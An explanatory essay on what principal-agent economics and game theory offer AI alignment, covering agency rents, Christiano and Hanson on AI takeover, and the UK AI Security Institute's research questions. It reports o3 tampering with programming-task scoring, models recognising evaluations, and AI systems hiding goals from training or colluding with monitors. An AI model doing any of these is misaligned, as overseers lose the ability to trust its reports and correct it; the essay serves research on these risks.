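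Since 2018 the missing knowledge has become less of a problem. A current language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing and can explain why people mind broken vases, but it may not act on that knowledge. In June 2025 METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3, then one of the most capable models, had tampered with the scoring of some programming tasks instead of doing the work. When the researchers asked whether the user would want this, o3 answered no, so knowing the norm had not been enough to stop it from exploiting a gap in the reward.

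*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that researchers have done little to work out what the theory implies for language models. The analogy is also incomplete, because a mover who breaks a vase can lose money or his reputation, and an AI system has neither in the ordinary sense. A court can hold the developer liable, which gives the developer a reason to be careful, but liability affects the system's behavior only through the precautions the developer takes.

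### Agents who know more than their employers

A principal-agent model describes someone who hires another person to act for her but cannot fully observe what he does. Suppose an owner's project has a 90 per cent chance of success if her manager works hard and a 50 per cent chance if he does not. Hard work costs him $20 worth of effort, and she sees only whether the project succeeds. A $50 bonus for success is just enough to get him to work hard, because doing so raises his average bonus by $20, from $25 to $45. If the owner could watch him, she would have to pay him only $20, and economists call the extra $25 he receives an agency rent.

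Better monitoring reduces the rent. If an inspection cut a lazy manager's chance of getting the bonus to 10 per cent, a bonus of $25 would be enough, and the rent would fall to $2.50. The owner could also remove the original rent by charging the manager $25 for the job, but many agents cannot or will not pay in advance.

In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how people might gradually lose control of AI systems. Some systems would come to seek influence and exploit every standard people used to judge them, until people could no longer recover from a widespread failure. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this fear did not fit the large literature on agency failures. If AI systems took over, their rents would be enormous, and he thought economists had found no reason to expect rents on that scale.

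Economists did not build the models to study such a takeover. The manager in the example can only work or be lazy, so the owner's loss is small. If he could also empty the company's bank account and escape, a $50 bonus would hardly matter. *And the AI would have got away with it too if...* makes this objection and points out that human agents betray their principals when they expect to get away with it. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on whether courts, rivals or other institutions could detect and punish a powerful AI system.

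Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, found that the literature seldom covers agents far more capable than their principals. In a typical model, the owner does not know how hard the manager works, but she understands the job and knows what he could do. Carlier and Davidson also found that small changes in the assumptions often change the results, which makes the results risky to apply to a new case. They thought agency rents were too narrow a measure, because an agent can do far more damage than he gains. Their findings weaken Hanson's argument but do not show that Christiano was right, because the literature is poor evidence either way about a situation it hardly considers.

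The models have since become more relevant in practice, because companies now let AI agents carry out long tasks and supervise one another. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists already have precise terms for much of what alignment researchers call scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the cost of checking work as the main limit on growth, because it falls more slowly than the cost of doing the work. If an AI agent can write a report for $1 and an expert charges $100 to check it, checking accounts for most of the cost of a reliable report, and a firm in a hurry will be tempted to skip it.

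Recent experiments suggest that monitoring is harder than the standard economic models assume. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that extra training had greatly reduced covert rule-breaking by o3 and a smaller model. Both models also became more likely to remark that someone was testing them, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness accounted for part of the improvement. The owner in the textbook model knows that the manager may behave better during an inspection, but an AI developer also has to worry that training has taught the system to recognize inspections.

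### Recruiting economists

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has begun to pay economists and game theorists to work on such problems. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with over £15 million from several governments, companies and charities. The fund has since grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and offers researchers up to £1 million, or sometimes more. According to the UK government's page on the grants, progress "won't come from one discipline alone". In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, AISI says that it deliberately chose areas it thinks AI safety researchers underrate. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries in the first round and awarded 60 grants, in fields that include economics.

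UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* sets out questions for economists, several of which start from cases where a standard result no longer holds. One concerns contracts when the principal does not know everything the agent could do. Suppose an owner gives her agent a fifth of whatever he produces. She knows one method that produces $100 and costs him $10 in effort, so his $20 share would leave him with $10. He may know other methods, but he will use one only if it also leaves him with at least $10. That method must produce at least $50, of which she keeps at least $40. The economist Gabriel Carroll proved in 2015 that simple shares like this give the principal the best possible guarantee.

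The proof assumes that no action can do the principal severe harm. Suppose the agent discovers an effortless method that produces $100 on 99 occasions out of 100 and destroys $1 million of the owner's property on the other. The agent does not pay for the damage, so he prefers this method, which on average earns him $19.80 and costs the owner nearly $10,000. AISI does not want to assume that an AI system could never take such actions, so it asks economists to find the best arrangement when making a system safer also makes it less useful.

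Other questions concern what an AI system would choose to reveal. Suppose 30 of every 100 programs that a system writes are safe, and a developer will use a program only if it is at least 50 per cent likely to be safe. With no other information, the developer uses none of them. Now suppose the system chooses the safety test, and its goal is to have as many programs accepted as possible. Its best test passes all 30 safe programs and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. A program that passes is then exactly 50 per cent likely to be safe, so the developer uses all 60, including the 30 unsafe ones, despite understanding the test perfectly. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed this kind of persuasion in 2011, and AISI asks whether a developer could get more information by restricting what the system may send.

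AISI points out that the analogy with human persuasion is incomplete. Economists usually take the sender's goals as fixed, but a developer can change an AI system's goals by retraining it in response to what it does, a power no employer has over a manager. But a system that recognizes it is in training may conceal its goals to avoid having them changed. The same issue affects debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge which is right.

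Other questions concern agreements between AI systems. Game theorists usually assume that a player cannot prove what he will do later, but an AI system might be able to do so by showing others part of its code. That could help systems cooperate, but it could also help a system collude with the one assigned to monitor it. AISI therefore asks how independent the monitor needs to be from the system it monitors. It also asks which theories of limited rationality would best predict the behaviour of a system that is neither human nor perfectly rational.

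### Warnings about economists' habits

Some alignment researchers think that training in economics can make people worse at reasoning about advanced AI, mainly about its effects on the economy. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025), the researcher Steven Byrnes argues that economists have different intuitions about labour and capital. They expect a growing population to create new demand as well as new workers, so wages need not fall, but they expect the price of a machine to fall towards the cost of making it. An AI system that could do everything an ambitious adult can do would have features of both a worker and a machine. If copies of it cost $1 an hour to run, an employer would have little reason to pay a person $30 for the same work, however much new demand the copies created.

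One commenter found Byrnes's post unnecessarily uncharitable and pointed to a growing group of economists who take such systems seriously. Byrnes conceded he might have overdone the sarcasm and said he did not blame economists more than other groups. Another commenter thought Byrnes's complaint was about some economists rather than economics itself, which has concepts, such as human capital, that blur the distinction between labour and machines.

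Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, argues more generally in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) that the mathematics in economic papers is usually right and the hard part is choosing the assumptions. An economist can start with a conclusion and find a model that produces it, so the mathematics may add less support than it seems to. Kulveit's main example is the assumption that people have fairly stable preferences of their own. Parents can easily change what a five-year-old wants, and he thinks AI systems much more capable than people might be able to do the same to adults. Stigler and Becker's rule of fixed tastes would be least useful in that situation.

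A reader objected that Kulveit had not pointed to a specific model whose conclusions fail when these assumptions change. Kulveit replied by naming Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and Philip Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, and said both depend on implicit assumptions he considers very unlikely. A sceptical economist would still want to see which results change and by how much.

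Kulveit does not want economists to stay away, and he names Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia as one who avoids these mistakes. The organizers of a workshop on the aftermath of advanced AI published and recommended a lecture by Korinek on the economics of transformative AI. Conitzer and colleagues, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, likewise invite social choice specialists to work with alignment researchers.

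The discipline itself may discourage economists who want to accept such invitations. Jakub Growiec, an economist who broadly agrees with both Byrnes and Kulveit, has proposed dividing the economy into physical work and information processing instead of labour and capital. He commented that reviewers dislike unfamiliar set-ups and journal editors prefer to avoid risk. In his experience, a small modification of an established model is much easier to publish.
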